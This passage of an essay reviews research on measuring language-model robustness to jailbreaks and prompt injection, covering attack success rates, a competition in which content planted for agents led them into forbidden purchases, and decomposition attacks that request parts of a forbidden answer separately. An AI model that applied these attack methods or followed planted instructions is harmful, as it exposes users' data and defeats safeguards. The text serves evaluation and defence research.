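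Their argument about definition starts from the lack of a correct label and of a bound on inputs. They add that adversaries now have more freedom to change the model itself. Researchers never allowed adversaries to retrain an image classifier to make mistakes, because doing so would have achieved nothing of interest. But someone who retrains a language model until it gives dangerous instructions has got what they wanted, even if the model has become useless for everything else.

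Rando and colleagues say the problems are harder to solve because good attacks are harder to find. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an algorithm can calculate which small change will raise a classifier's loss the most. Text can only change by whole tokens, so the same calculation is a much poorer guide to which change to make. When they were writing, people still found stronger attacks than algorithms did, and the later competition run by Nasr and colleagues suggested the same. Developers who have no automatic way to generate strong attacks end up training their models against attacks they already know.

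Unannounced changes to commercial models make them harder to evaluate. When researchers report an attack, the developer often patches the model or adds a filter. This protects users, but a later tester who finds that the attack no longer works cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or has only learned to recognise one prompt.

Schwinn and colleagues point out that testers of language models also lose a simple check. Testers of image classifiers could detect a faulty evaluation by removing the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed, so if the attack still failed, something was wrong with it. With language models the adversary already has no such limit, and automated attacks often fail even on models without special defences. A low success rate can therefore come from either a weak attack or a robust model.

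Their remedy is to divide the subject into measurable parts and accept that a single paper need not cover all of it. They want researchers to use open models that others can retest, and to compare results on shared leaderboards. Rando and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers state whether they are looking for real security flaws or trying to understand robustness scientifically, and that for the second purpose they work on formal, narrow problems. They argue that if the field cannot solve those, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

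Some recent results are hard to reconcile with the claim that there has been no progress at all. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises such as encoded text succeeded in only 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. FAR.AI's comparison shows that getting past some companies' safeguards costs an attacker at least fifty times as much as getting past others', though a comparison made at one date cannot show improvement over time. Rando and colleagues would probably count these as gains in the average case, where they accept there has been progress, but they see hardly any in the worst case. Franco's other results support their view of the worst case. Repeated rewriting still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests, usually within one or two steps, and a newer model did no better than an older one.

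### Testing the replies

Supporters of the wider research can reply that it looks harder only because it now deals with real security problems. Researchers always knew that restricting attacks to tiny pixel changes was a simplification. They could set a similar limit for language models, such as letting the adversary add only a fixed number of words, but few attackers would keep to it.

The 2025 competition supports this reply. The most successful attacks went through content planted for an agent to read, which an exercise about small changes to a user's prompt would never have included. The competition also shows that a realistic problem can have a clear measure of failure. An agent's log records whether it made a forbidden purchase, and Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that testers can measure success directly. In the hospital's specification,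 the requirement about hijacked actions is both realistic and easy to judge. The difficulty they describe is much more serious for restricted answers, where the result depended on 14 disputed cases, and harmful text may be the hardest kind of failure to measure clearly.

Some researchers think that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, because a classifier has to give each image the right label, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an adversary can ask for the parts of a forbidden answer separately, as in the work of Glukhov and colleagues. Rando and colleagues also note that methods of detecting unwanted behaviour from a model's internal state have failed before, first for altered images and then for language models.

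The reply does hold for outputs that no honest user needs. A provider can block sexual images of children without asking who wants them or why. But most of the hospital's requirements depend on context, as the rules about Anna's notes do, so the assistant has to classify the request after all. The medical clerk in the competition also had to classify requests.

A more modest reply is that several imperfect safeguards, layered together, may make successful attacks rare or difficult enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems protect users but object that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

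FAR.AI's results are the best evidence for imperfect safeguards, whether layered or not. An amateur with a few hundred dollars could have used this method to get a universal jailbreak for two of the four models, but not for the other two. However, the same amateur can take a refused request to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak, as FAR.AI points out, so one company's safeguards may protect its reputation better than they protect the public. The hospital is in a better position, since a fraudster who wants Anna's notes cannot get them from another company's chatbot.

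How rare failures must be depends on the harm they cause. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives each jailbreak up to three points for how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A developer could then act at once on jailbreaks that add a lot of ability and tolerate those that add little. But the scale measures added ability against the tools available at the time, so it has the moving baseline criticised earlier. The forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft.

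The tolerances in the general definition allow for imperfect protection, but very small ones are hard to confirm. The hospital could check its 1% limit on harmful answers with a few hundred requests, but 30,000 attempts that exposed no notes were not enough to confirm its limit on exposed notes. For the worst harms, a developer needs some reason for confidence besides testing.
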